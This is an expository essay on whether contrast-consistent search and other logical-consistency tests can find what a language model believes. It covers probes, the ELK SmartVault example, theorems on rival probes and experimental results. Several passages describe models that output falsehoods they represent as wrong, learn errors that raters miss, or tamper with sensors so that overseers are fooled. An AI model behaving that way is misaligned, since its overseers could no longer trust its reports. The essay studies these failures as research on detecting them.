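# Does logical consistency uniquely pick out what a language model believes?

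## What would it mean to find a model's beliefs by their consistency?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and doing this well requires it to represent a good deal about the world. Researchers have tried to identify which statements a model treats as true by examining its internal workings. Most of their methods start from examples that people have labeled true or false. A smaller group uses logical consistency instead of labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so the model's internal representation of truth should assign them opposite values. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the leading method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It interested people concerned with AI safety because a method that needs no human labels might work even on questions that no human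 can answer. But a model may also contain logically consistent representations of things other than its own beliefs.

### Reading a model from the inside

A model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It recomputes these lists layer by layer, moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. The final list at the last token determines the probability of every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (an example from Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. Each token has thousands of them at each layer, and anyone with the model's weights can record them all exactly.

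A feature is a property of the input that one can read from the model's activations, such as a noun being plural or a film review being favorable. If one treats the activations at some layer as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, a feature often corresponds to a direction in that space, and texts with the property lie further along that direction than texts without it. Truth seems to correspond roughly to a direction too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that Marks and Tegmark found that models represent truth as an approximately linear direction, and that Li and colleagues made models more truthful by intervening along it.

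To read a feature, researchers train a probe, a small classifier separate from the model that takes the activations as its only input and never sees the text. A linear probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b),

where φ(x) stands for the activations on text x, θ is a list of weights that picks out a direction, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes θ and b and leaves the model alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring, from nothing but a brain scan of someone who is considering a claim, whether that person believes it. Probes have a decent record elsewhere: researchers have used them to recover the state of the board from a model that plays Othello. They also have a standing weakness, which is that a probe finds *some* difference between two groups of activations, and the difference may be truth or may be another property that happens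 to separate the same groups.

CCS works on contrast pairs, which are two texts that give opposite answers to the same question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The texts differ only in the last word, so their activations should differ mainly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues want only the difference in truth, so they average the activations of all the "Yes" texts in the dataset and subtract that average from the activations of each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of what the texts in each group have in common. The difference in truth should remain, because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Any other property that goes with "Yes" on some questions and with "No" on the rest should also remain, such as whether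 a particular person would agree with the answer.

### Four answers to one question

The true answer to "Are cats mammals?" is also the answer the model outputs, the answer an ordinary person would give, and the answer the model itself represents as true. These four kinds of answer match on a great many of the questions that researchers can easily check, which is a large part of why the subject is hard.

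A language model can output falsehoods for reasons other than ignorance, and Burns and colleagues list several. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a chatbot that learns to keep its users engaged may produce compelling falsehoods. If raters reward whatever looks right to them, a model may learn to produce errors that the raters miss. In each case, the model might have more accurate information than it outputs. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal state ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. Its experiments strongly indicated that models do have hidden knowledge. This is good evidence that outputs don't fully reveal a model's internal information, but weaker evidence about its beliefs, because the rankings are scored against the truth and a model can have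 false beliefs.

The gap between truth and belief gets its clearest treatment from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine a football referee who relies on linesmen with an accuracy of 99%. When the linesmen err, his call is honest and false. A second referee has perfect linesmen but thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report; he too is honest, and he too is wrong. Formally, an answer y to a question about some variable Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

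Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′,

where the probabilities come from the speaker's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, the two notions merge for an agent that is capable enough and sees enough to settle the question. For a model that is sometimes mistaken they stay apart, and then accuracy is an awkward score for a belief detector. A probe that gave the right answer wherever the model was wrong would get full marks and would be reading something other than the model's beliefs. Researchers score by accuracy anyway, because they have no independent record of what a model believes.

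### What counts as a belief

Some researchers doubt that language models have any beliefs to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein trace the doubt to Bender and to Shanahan, and to the argument that a bare language model cannot really know things because it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses what a system was optimized for with how it achieves it. Natural selection favored reproduction, and humans came to track the truth, in some domains and some of the time, as a by-product. This reply seems right, but it leaves open whether any given model tracks the truth. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the similarly modest view that one can ascribe beliefs to a model without supposing that they are just like human ones, much as people do with animals.

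Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a critique of CCS, mostly avoid the philosophy. They care that "something in an LLM's weights causes it to make consistently successful predictions", and they want to find it. This working definition is useful but loose, because information about what astrologers believe also helps a model predict text by astrologers, and nobody would call that information the model's own view. On Herrmann and Levinstein's stricter account, a model represents truth internally if it tags sentences as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and uses the tags to work out what to output. Coherence is one of their four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, uniformity and use.

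Other definitions use only a model's outputs. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a model "encodes" a fact if it can produce the fact when given the context in which it originally appeared. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a single number z between 0 and 1 that underlies many different responses. They tested models on 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave each model 16 differently framed requests, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for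 weaker ones.

Smolin and Wilder had to restrict how z could translate into responses (for example, a higher z must never make the corresponding action less likely), because a flexible enough translation would let one number encode any behavior. Their result makes it harder to claim that talking about the best models' beliefs is pointless. A sceptic can still accept all their results and deny that z is a belief, and Smolin and Wilder set aside the question of whether it is one. A probe would also need a direction in the activations that carries z, and a pattern in behavior doesn't show that one exists.

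### Why human labels run out

If people could label enough statements correctly, they could train a probe, or the model itself, on the labels and would not need a clever search. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard account of why this fails. It describes an AI that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault by operating many sensors and actuators. The AI contains a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and the AI carries out actions whose footage they would approve.

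Some of those action sequences keep the diamond safe. Others might replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The footage looks the same in each case, but a predictor that correctly forecasts footage of a diamond *because* of the tampering must have represented the tampering somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in cases like this, where people cannot check the report.

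The obvious attempt is to add a reporter, a further part of the network that uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest on the hard ones. (This hope has since acquired the name easy-to-hard generalization.) Christiano and colleagues point out that two quite different reporters would do equally well in training:

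- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, the translator finds the position of the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack" accordingly.
- The human simulator takes the footage and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

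The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every scene that people label correctly, so they have the same training loss on those scenes, and it is not obvious which one training would produce. Where the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

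Friedl and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the feedback need not come from a person. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in situations outside it, and suppose the training procedure is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. Then the procedure may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is fully capable by the training objective is the evaluation simulator. The weak point of the impossibility result is the assumption that training is indifferent. Actual training favors some solutions over others that fit equally well, and it could favor honesty, but nobody has a good argument that it does. The theorem also covers only feedback on behavior, and Friedl and colleagues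 suggest feedback from inside the model as one practical direction.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in present-day training, where models can learn their teachers' mistakes or become more convincing without becoming more accurate. The paper covers easy-to-hard generalization alongside unsupervised elicitation, which draws answers from a model without any correct labels. CCS is an unsupervised method.

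### The proposal and the three claims inside it

Burns and colleagues start from the idea that truth is useful for many tasks, so training can lead a model to represent it even when its outputs are unreliable. Their distinctive proposal is a possible way to recognize that representation without being told any answers. They write that truth satisfies "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". CCS uses one such property, negation consistency, and trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to the two halves of each contrast pair.

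The test excludes many features. For example, a feature that tracks whether a text mentions an animal fails because it has the same value for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The search also uses no answers supplied by people, so its results can't be copied from human labels.

The search may still find the human simulator. A person fooled by the SmartVault camera accepts "the diamond is on the pedestal" and rejects "the diamond is not on the pedestal", and these answers are consistent but wrong. If a model has learned from its training text what people would say, that feature may pass the test as well as the model's own belief does. Christiano and colleagues had already considered consistency checks as a way to favor the direct translator, and judged them insufficient. The phrase "few other features" leaves room for such a rival, so it helps to break the proposal into three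 claims that can fail separately.

*Existence* is the claim that the model has a feature for what the model itself takes to be true, and that this feature is consistent enough to pass the test and simple enough for a probe to read. The claim could be false because the model's beliefs contradict one another, or because its knowledge has no connection to sentences. For example, a network that has only played Go has a lot of information about Go, but none of it is in the form of statements that are true or false.

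*Uniqueness* is the claim that at most one feature passes the consistency test. Together with existence, it would be enough to identify the model's belief, because any passing feature a search found would be the belief. Uniqueness alone would not be enough, since the only passing feature might represent what a human would say. Of the three claims, uniqueness is the easiest to challenge by argument alone, because a second passing feature would refute it. Whether it holds also depends on the test, since a second feature that is consistent under negation might not be consistent across "and", "or" and "if".

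*Selection* is the claim that, when several features pass, the search finds the belief and not one of its rivals. Farquhar and colleagues prove that rival probes with a perfect score exist, but add that this does not show that CCS would learn them, or even that a linear probe could express them. Which probe CCS learns depends on the wording of the prompt, the optimization algorithm and the model. Much may depend on salience, meaning how strongly a feature stands out in the activations. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs, political leaning and sentiment among the features that might stand out more than truth. If uniqueness fails, the whole proposal depends on selection, which has to be tested for each model and each kind of question. High accuracy on questions like the one about cats does not establish selection, since a probe for what people would say gets those right too.

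## How many sets of answers pass a test of logical consistency?

The sentences A, "Cats are mammals", and B, "Paris is in Spain", have no logical bearing on each other. Adding their negations, the conjunction "A and B", and the negation of that conjunction makes six sentences. A labeling marks each sentence true or false, so there are 2⁶ = 64 labelings. Many are absurd, such as the one that marks all six true.

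Negation consistency reduces the 64 labelings to 2³ = 8, because the six sentences form three pairs of a sentence and its negation, and the label of one member fixes the label of the other. The rule for "and" removes half of these eight, because a conjunction must be true if both of its parts are true and false otherwise.

| A | B | "A and B" | Passes the rule for "and"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
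| true | true | false | no |
| true | false | true | no |
| true | false | false | yes |
| false | true | true | no |
| false | true | false | yes |
| false | false | true | no |
| false | false | false | yes |

Each of the four remaining labelings describes a possible world, meaning one combination of truth values for A and B. In the actual world, cats are mammals and Paris is not in Spain. But the labeling for a world where cats are not mammals and Paris is in Spain also passes both rules, even though it is wrong about A, B and their negations.

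### Swapping true and false

The labeling that differs most from the correct one swaps every "true" with "false". It also passes the negation rule, because a sentence and its negation still have opposite labels after the swap. Adding more questions doesn't change this. Negation consistency can therefore sort sentences into two groups at best, without identifying which group is true.

The rule for "and" can reveal that the true and false labels have been swapped, but only if the set includes a conjunction with exactly one true part. If A is true and B is false, "A and B" is false. The swap makes A false, B true and "A and B" true, which breaks the rule because a true conjunction can't have a false part. If A and B are both true, the swap makes A, B and "A and B" all false, which the rule allows. If A and B are both false, the swap makes all three true, which the rule also allows.

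In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how to use this without labels. They start with two statements that the method has put into different groups, so that one is true and the other false, and give the model their conjunction. The group the conjunction falls into is the false group. (The disjunction, "one or the other", should fall into the true group.) This works in principle if the model can handle conjunctions, but in their own evaluations they used a simpler procedure that needs labels.

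### Full logic and probabilities

The same counting works for any n sentences that are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them could be true, together with any number of compounds built from them with "not", "and", "or" and "if". The truth of a compound depends only on the truth of its parts, so each way of labeling the n basic sentences gives exactly one consistent labeling of the whole set. There are therefore exactly 2ⁿ consistent labelings, one for each possible world.

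Testing more compound sentences doesn't lower this number. Up to logical equivalence, one can build 16 sentences from A and B. There are 65,536 ways to label these sentences true or false. Of these, 256 pass the negation rule, and only four pass every rule, corresponding to the same four worlds as before. With 100 independent sentences instead of two, about 10³⁰ labelings pass every rule.

Information from outside logic does lower the number. If someone tells us that A is true, two of the four worlds remain. In general, each label on an independent sentence halves the count, but we learn nothing from it about the other sentences. Labels on questions that people can check give us information about questions they can't check only if some premise connects the two, and that premise must also come from outside logic.

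A model may also be uncertain, in which case probabilities describe its beliefs better than true and false do. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and this turns out to mean that they are a weighted average of possible worlds. For A and B, the weights are

- both true: P(A and B)
- only A true: P(A) − P(A and B)
- only B true: P(B) − P(A and B)
- neither true: 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A and B).

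These always add up to 1, and the probabilities are coherent exactly when none of the four is negative. Any four non-negative weights that add up to 1 give coherent probabilities. For example, if A and B each have probability 0.7, the conjunction can have any probability from 0.4 to 0.7. Negation consistency alone would also allow 0.1 or 0.9, as long as the probabilities of the conjunction and its negation added up to 1.

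Full coherence is thus a much stronger test than negation consistency, but infinitely many sets of answers still pass it, because every mixture of the four worlds is coherent. If every probability must also be 0 or 1, only the four unmixed worlds remain. Separately, real models may violate the rules of probability.

### Russell's objection

Philosophers met this problem in a debate about what truth is. According to a coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that false propositions can cohere with a set too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of propositions and "Jane Austen died in her bed" with another. A coherence theorist needs a reason to prefer the second set, and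 can't say that it fits the facts.

Preferring the most comprehensive set doesn't always leave just one, because two sets can be equally large. In the six-sentence example, all four consistent labelings tie because each marks three sentences true. Preferring the simplest set may also leave ties.

Some idealists apparently thought that the tie could never arise. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell says followers of Hegel held that any set of propositions other than the whole truth contradicts itself, so logic alone is enough to reject it. (Historians dispute whether the British idealists held a coherence theory at all; *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?* notes that A. J. Ayer argued in 1952 that they did not.) The counting argument refutes the view Russell describes for the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". Anyone who wants to keep that view would have to explain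 what further logical connection makes "Paris is in Spain" contradict itself.

A better reply from coherence theorists is that the specified set must be one that people actually believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged. This may answer Russell's version of the objection, but it doesn't help us find out what a model believes, because we would already have to know which set the model believes to apply it.

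Adding sentences about belief to the test wouldn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a later version of the objection, by Walker, in which the fictional set contains both "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" and the proposition that people believe this. A wrong labeling can likewise mark both "Paris is in Spain" and "This model believes that Paris is in Spain" as true. The second sentence is false because of how the model works, and we can't discover that by comparing sentences.

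Russell's objection applies less directly to CCS than to the coherence theory, because CCS uses consistency to search for truth, not to define it. CCS also searches only among features that a probe can read from the activations. A model might have such features for only a handful of the 10³⁰ consistent labelings of 100 sentences, and CCS depends on that number being small.

### The CCS loss

CCS uses only negation consistency, the weakest of the tests above. Write x⁺ for the text that answers a question "Yes" and x⁻ for the text that answers it "No". The first step, normalization, subtracts each group's average (μ⁺ or μ⁻) from its activations:

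φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺,  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Call the probe's outputs on the two normalized texts p⁺ and p⁻. They should represent the probability that the "Yes" text is true and the probability that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly it does, which Burns and colleagues define for each question as

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

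and average over all the questions.

The consistency term on the left is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text would meet this condition but be useless, so the confidence term on the right penalizes it. The confidence term is zero when the smaller of the two numbers is zero, and it gives the 0.5 probe a loss of 0.25. On its own, the confidence term would also allow a useless probe, one that gives 0 to every text, but the consistency term adds 1 to that probe's loss.

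The loss penalizes a probe for accurately reporting that a model is unsure. Suppose a probe reads the model's real probabilities, which are 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No". These are coherent because they sum to 1, but the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09. A probe that gives 1 and 0 on the basis of something irrelevant has a loss of zero.

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the same quantity, and they may differ slightly. CCS averages them,

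p̃(q) = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)],

and compares the result with 0.5. It still has to decide whether a value above 0.5 means "Yes" or "No", because of the true/false swap. A linear probe can always express the swap: reversing the signs of θ and b turns every output p into 1 − p. Burns and colleagues evaluate both options on the test set and report whichever is more accurate. This uses the labels to settle a single yes-or-no choice, which is a small amount of supervision, but it also means that the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

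### Every labeling has a perfect probe

Farquhar and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a probe for any yes/no property of questions can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way. Then the probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) has a loss of zero, and its averaged prediction is h(q).

The table compares three probes on three questions. The first probe detects the truth, the second detects whether the question starts with the word "Is", and the third gives 0.4 for every input. Each cell for a question shows p⁺ and then p⁻.

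| Question | Right answer | Truth | Starts with "Is" | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | no | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Is Oslo in Norway? | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Consistency term | | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Confidence term | | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Loss | | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

For the constant probe, the consistency term is (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and the confidence term is 0.4² = 0.16. No other constant does better, because a constant k has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1, which is smallest at k = 0.4. So the loss does separate probes that use the input from constant probes, but it doesn't separate a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the first word of the question.

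For any h that labels each question 0 or 1, the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. This holds whatever h is about. With n questions there are 2ⁿ choices of h, and these are exactly the labelings that pass the negation rule.

If the questions are logically independent, each of these labelings also corresponds to a possible world. In the world that matches the first-word probe's answers, Paris is in Spain, Oslo is in Norway, and cats are not mammals. Adding the rule for "and" would not exclude that labeling of the three basic questions, but it might exclude the first-word *feature* if the test included compound questions. The first word of "Is Oslo in Norway and are cats mammals?" is "Is", so the feature gives "yes" for the conjunction and "no" for its second part. Stronger tests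 can remove crude surface features in this way, but they can't remove a feature whose values on compound questions follow from its values on their parts, such as the opinion of a mistaken but logical person.

### Imperfect probes have rivals too

A real probe's outputs come from the function σ, which never quite reaches 0 or 1. The second theorem in Farquhar and colleagues shows that, after a small correction to the loss, truth has no advantage even when probes are imperfect in this way.

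The correction concerns the best constant of 0.4. There is no good reason to prefer it to 0.6, and the preference arises because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with the symmetric form

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²,

under which 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good. They use this version in their experiments as well.

Now take any probe p, and let f(q) be the answer it gives to each question, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Let g be any other set of answers. The theorem constructs a new probe p′ that gives the answers g and has exactly the same loss as p. For two numbers s and r between 0 and 1, define

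s ⊕ r = (1 − s)r + (1 − r)s,

which equals s if r = 0 and 1 − s if r = 1. The new probe is

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

for both texts x in the pair. In words, if p already gives the answer that g requires, leave its outputs alone, and if it doesn't, subtract both of them from 1.

Suppose that p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3. The consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the symmetric confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the average is 0.75, so the answer is "Yes". After the flip, p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.7. The consistency term is (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is again 0.04, but the average is 0.25, so the answer is "No". For any pair of outputs, the flip leaves both terms unchanged, because it only changes the sign inside the first square and reorders the four numbers in the second. It also reverses the answer unless the average is exactly 0.5, an exception that hardly matters in practice.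 The original loss lacks this symmetry. It is 0.10 before the flip and 0.05 after it, so it would favor the flipped probe for a reason unrelated to truth.

We can flip the answer to each question separately. So, barring ties, if a probe for the model's beliefs has a certain loss, then for any other set of answers there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found the model's beliefs rather than some other set of answers.

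### Why balanced features survive the normalization

The theorems apply equally to all yes/no properties, but normalization favors balanced ones, which hold for about half of the questions.

Let h be +1 if a question has some feature and −1 if it doesn't. Let a be +1 if a text ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No". The probe in the first theorem gives a high number to the "Yes" text when h = +1 and to the "No" text when h = −1, so it reads the product h·a. Truth has the same form. If t is +1 when the right answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No", a text is true exactly when t·a = +1. This kind of combination is called an exclusive or (XOR). A comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post about what probes can read from models, likewise describes truth in contrast pairs as "fundamentally an XOR".

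Suppose, as a simplification, that the model's activations on a text are a sum

φ = c + a·u + h·v + h·a·w,

where c is the same for every text and u, v and w are directions for the answer, the feature and their product. Write h̄ for the average of h over the dataset. The average activations are c + u + h̄·v + h̄·w for the "Yes" texts and c − u + h̄·v − h̄·w for the "No" texts. Subtracting each average from its own group gives

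φ̃ = (h − h̄)·v + (h − h̄)·a·w.

The direction u is gone, as intended. The part along v is the same for both texts in a pair, so a probe that used only v would have p⁺ = p⁻ and would do no better than a constant. Under a post about the paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, one reader asked how a probe that detects a word present in both halves of a pair can have a low CCS loss. It can't, but a probe that depends on the product of that word and the answer can.

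The effect of normalization on the product depends on h̄. If h is the same for every question, then h − h̄ = 0 and normalization removes the product completely. If h is balanced, then h̄ = 0 and normalization leaves the product h·a unchanged. In between, the variance of h − h̄ is 1 − h̄², which is 0.36 for a feature that 90% of the questions have and about 0.04 for one that 99% have. A random word added to half of the questions, as in an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, is an ideal rival in this respect because it is balanced.

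The same calculation applies to truth. If the right answer to every question in the dataset were "Yes", normalization would remove truth along with the wording of the answer. Burns and colleagues balance the right answers in their datasets, so normalization leaves truth intact, but it also leaves every other balanced feature that the model combines with the answer. Further normalization probably could not remove those features without also removing truth, unless there were already some way to tell them apart.

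### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about which probes exist as mathematical functions, so they don't show whether a linear probe can express the rivals or whether training would find them.

The linear restriction excludes few labelings of the training questions when there are fewer texts than activation dimensions, as with a few hundred questions and several thousand dimensions. Unless the activations have linear dependencies that normalization didn't cause, one can choose θ to produce any outputs whose values before σ average to zero within each group. This can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes for every labeling except the two that answer "Yes" to everything or "No" to everything. Most of these probes just memorize, and a check on new questions would expose them because their outputs would be inconsistent or unconfident. In this respect the word "arbitrary" makes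 the first theorem sound more damaging than it is. The more serious rivals are probes that extend to new questions, which they can do only if the model itself represents some feature that the probe detects.

In particular, it has to represent the product h·a along a direction of its own. A linear probe can't compute the product from h and a separately. Suppose the probe's score is αh + βa + b. The two kinds of text with h·a = +1 score α + β + b and −α − β + b, which add up to 2b. The two with h·a = −1 score α − β + b and −α + β + b, which also add up to 2b. Separating the two groups would require the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible because the sums are equal.

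In the experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, probes could read many products of unrelated features, even where the products had no apparent use. The initial expectation, which would have been reassuring, was that models never compute such products. The discussion of the post offers two kinds of explanation. The products may be a by-product of interference. If computing one feature changes slightly but systematically when another is present, a probe can pick up the difference. Or the model may compute many combinations in its early layers because those layers lack the information to determine which ones the later layers will need. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a co-author of the critique of CCS suggests that products with the answer may be especially useful when a statement precedes "Yes" or "No", since the model needs one of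 them to work out whether the answer is right.

On either explanation, most of these products should be less salient than the features they combine, and truth might stand out among those features because it is useful for so many predictions. This is the best argument for CCS that the theorems don't rule out, but it isn't strong. An opinion that the model attributes to a character is also useful for prediction, so by the same argument it would be salient too.

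Training starts from random values of θ and adjusts them to reduce the loss, so its result depends partly on the starting point. Burns and colleagues run it ten times on each dataset and keep the run with the lowest loss. This helps avoid runs that failed to converge, but it gives no reason to expect the model's beliefs rather than another set of answers with an equally low loss.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS "becomes an empirical claim about inductive biases", a training procedure's tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. They also place the burden of proof on those who expect a linear probe to find knowledge rather than one of the many other things it could find. That seems fair for CCS, though they acknowledge that their theorems cover only the CCS loss and that a more specific consistency test might yield a better loss. The counting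 argument limits how much better it could be. A loss that enforced every rule of logic would rule out the first-word feature and many like it, but it would still be zero for one labeling per possible world. Which of these labelings a probe learned would again depend on the model and the training.

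## What do consistency searches find inside real models?

If CCS picked at random from the labelings that pass its test, it would answer about half of the questions correctly. It does better than that, so training must favor the correct labeling over most of the others that pass. Experiments since 2022 suggest that this happens because truth is often prominent in the activations, and that training no longer favors the correct labeling when something else is more prominent.

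### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all small by today's standards, and on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. The questions included whether a review was favorable, which topic an article covered, which ending of a story was more plausible, and whether one sentence followed from another. They used 1,000 examples from most datasets, 60% for training and 40% for testing, and averaged the results over about nine wordings of each task.

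Burns and colleagues mainly compared their method with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. Models often lean toward one answer whatever the question, so the researchers moved the threshold until half the answers fell on each side. They also trained a probe on the correct labels, as a rough ceiling for what a probe could achieve.

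| Model | Zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Probe trained on labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Almost two thirds of the four-point gain comes from T5, and without T5 the average gain is just under two points. CCS also falls more than 12 points short of the probe trained on labels, so it misses a good deal of the information about the right answers that the activations contain. When the wording of a task changed, the accuracy of CCS varied about half as much as that of zero-shot prompting, and this steadiness is arguably more impressive than its accuracy.

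Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when a model's outputs get worse. They put several wrongly answered questions before each prompt, hoping that the model would imitate the errors while still representing the right answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

A footnote in the paper greatly weakens this result, which otherwise looks like the case people wanted CCS for. A prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the original prefix may have lowered the model's accuracy just by being unusual. CCS also kept its accuracy only in UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question. In the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The test shows that internal information can survive when outputs get worse, but not that the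 model was giving answers it knew were false. Burns and colleagues didn't test any model that was deceiving someone.

The evidence that CCS finds something general is stronger. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. This rules out the possibility that CCS merely picks up a quirk of each dataset, but it could still be finding what a typical person would answer.

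### Twenty directions, and perhaps one feature

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) ran further checks on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a probe trained on labels reaches at least 90% accuracy, so the models clearly had the relevant information.

He first measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights, which averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. This is partly due to the true/false swap, which turns an accuracy of 25% into 75%. Presumably, right and wrong answers also lie far enough apart in the activations that even a random direction separates many of them. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and he doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets. Both points seem arithmetically right to me, but 50% is clearly the wrong baseline for judging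 what CCS training contributes.

Roger then asked whether CCS finds the only accurate probe. He trained 20 probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. When he trained on all the datasets together with UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Combinations of these directions often work too, so Roger estimated that singling out one candidate would take at least 20 yes-or-no pieces of information, whereas Burns had hoped a small number would be enough.

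Twenty directions could all measure a single feature, however. Suppose 20 thermometers hang in one room, each with its own small error. Reading only the first and reading only the second are orthogonal ways of measuring the temperature, since neither uses the other's reading, but both measure the same temperature. A commenter on Roger's post made essentially this point with algebra. Burns gave a similar reply, saying that if true and false answers form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will separate them, and that he cared only about whether the probes sort statements differently.

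In another experiment, Roger averaged the activations of the true texts, subtracted the average for the false texts, and removed the resulting direction from all the activations. Both CCS and probes trained on labels then fell to about 50% accuracy. This collapse is mostly a consequence of linear algebra and is weak evidence of how many truth-like features there are, though Burns took it as a sign that there is only one. Subtracting the average reading from all 20 thermometers would likewise leave only their errors, and another commenter got the same collapse with artificial data in which two separate dimensions each predicted the label.

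Comparing the probes' answers question by question would be more informative. Two probes that are each 90% accurate will agree on 82% of questions if their errors are independent (0.9² + 0.1²), and on all of them if they make the same errors. A majority vote would be a similar test, because it improves accuracy a lot when errors are independent and not at all when they are identical. Roger expected little benefit from combining the probes but didn't report trying it. Even if the probes agreed perfectly on these datasets, they might be detecting either truth or something that coincides with truth on easy questions. To tell which, we need questions where the two imply different answers.

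### How much work does consistency do?

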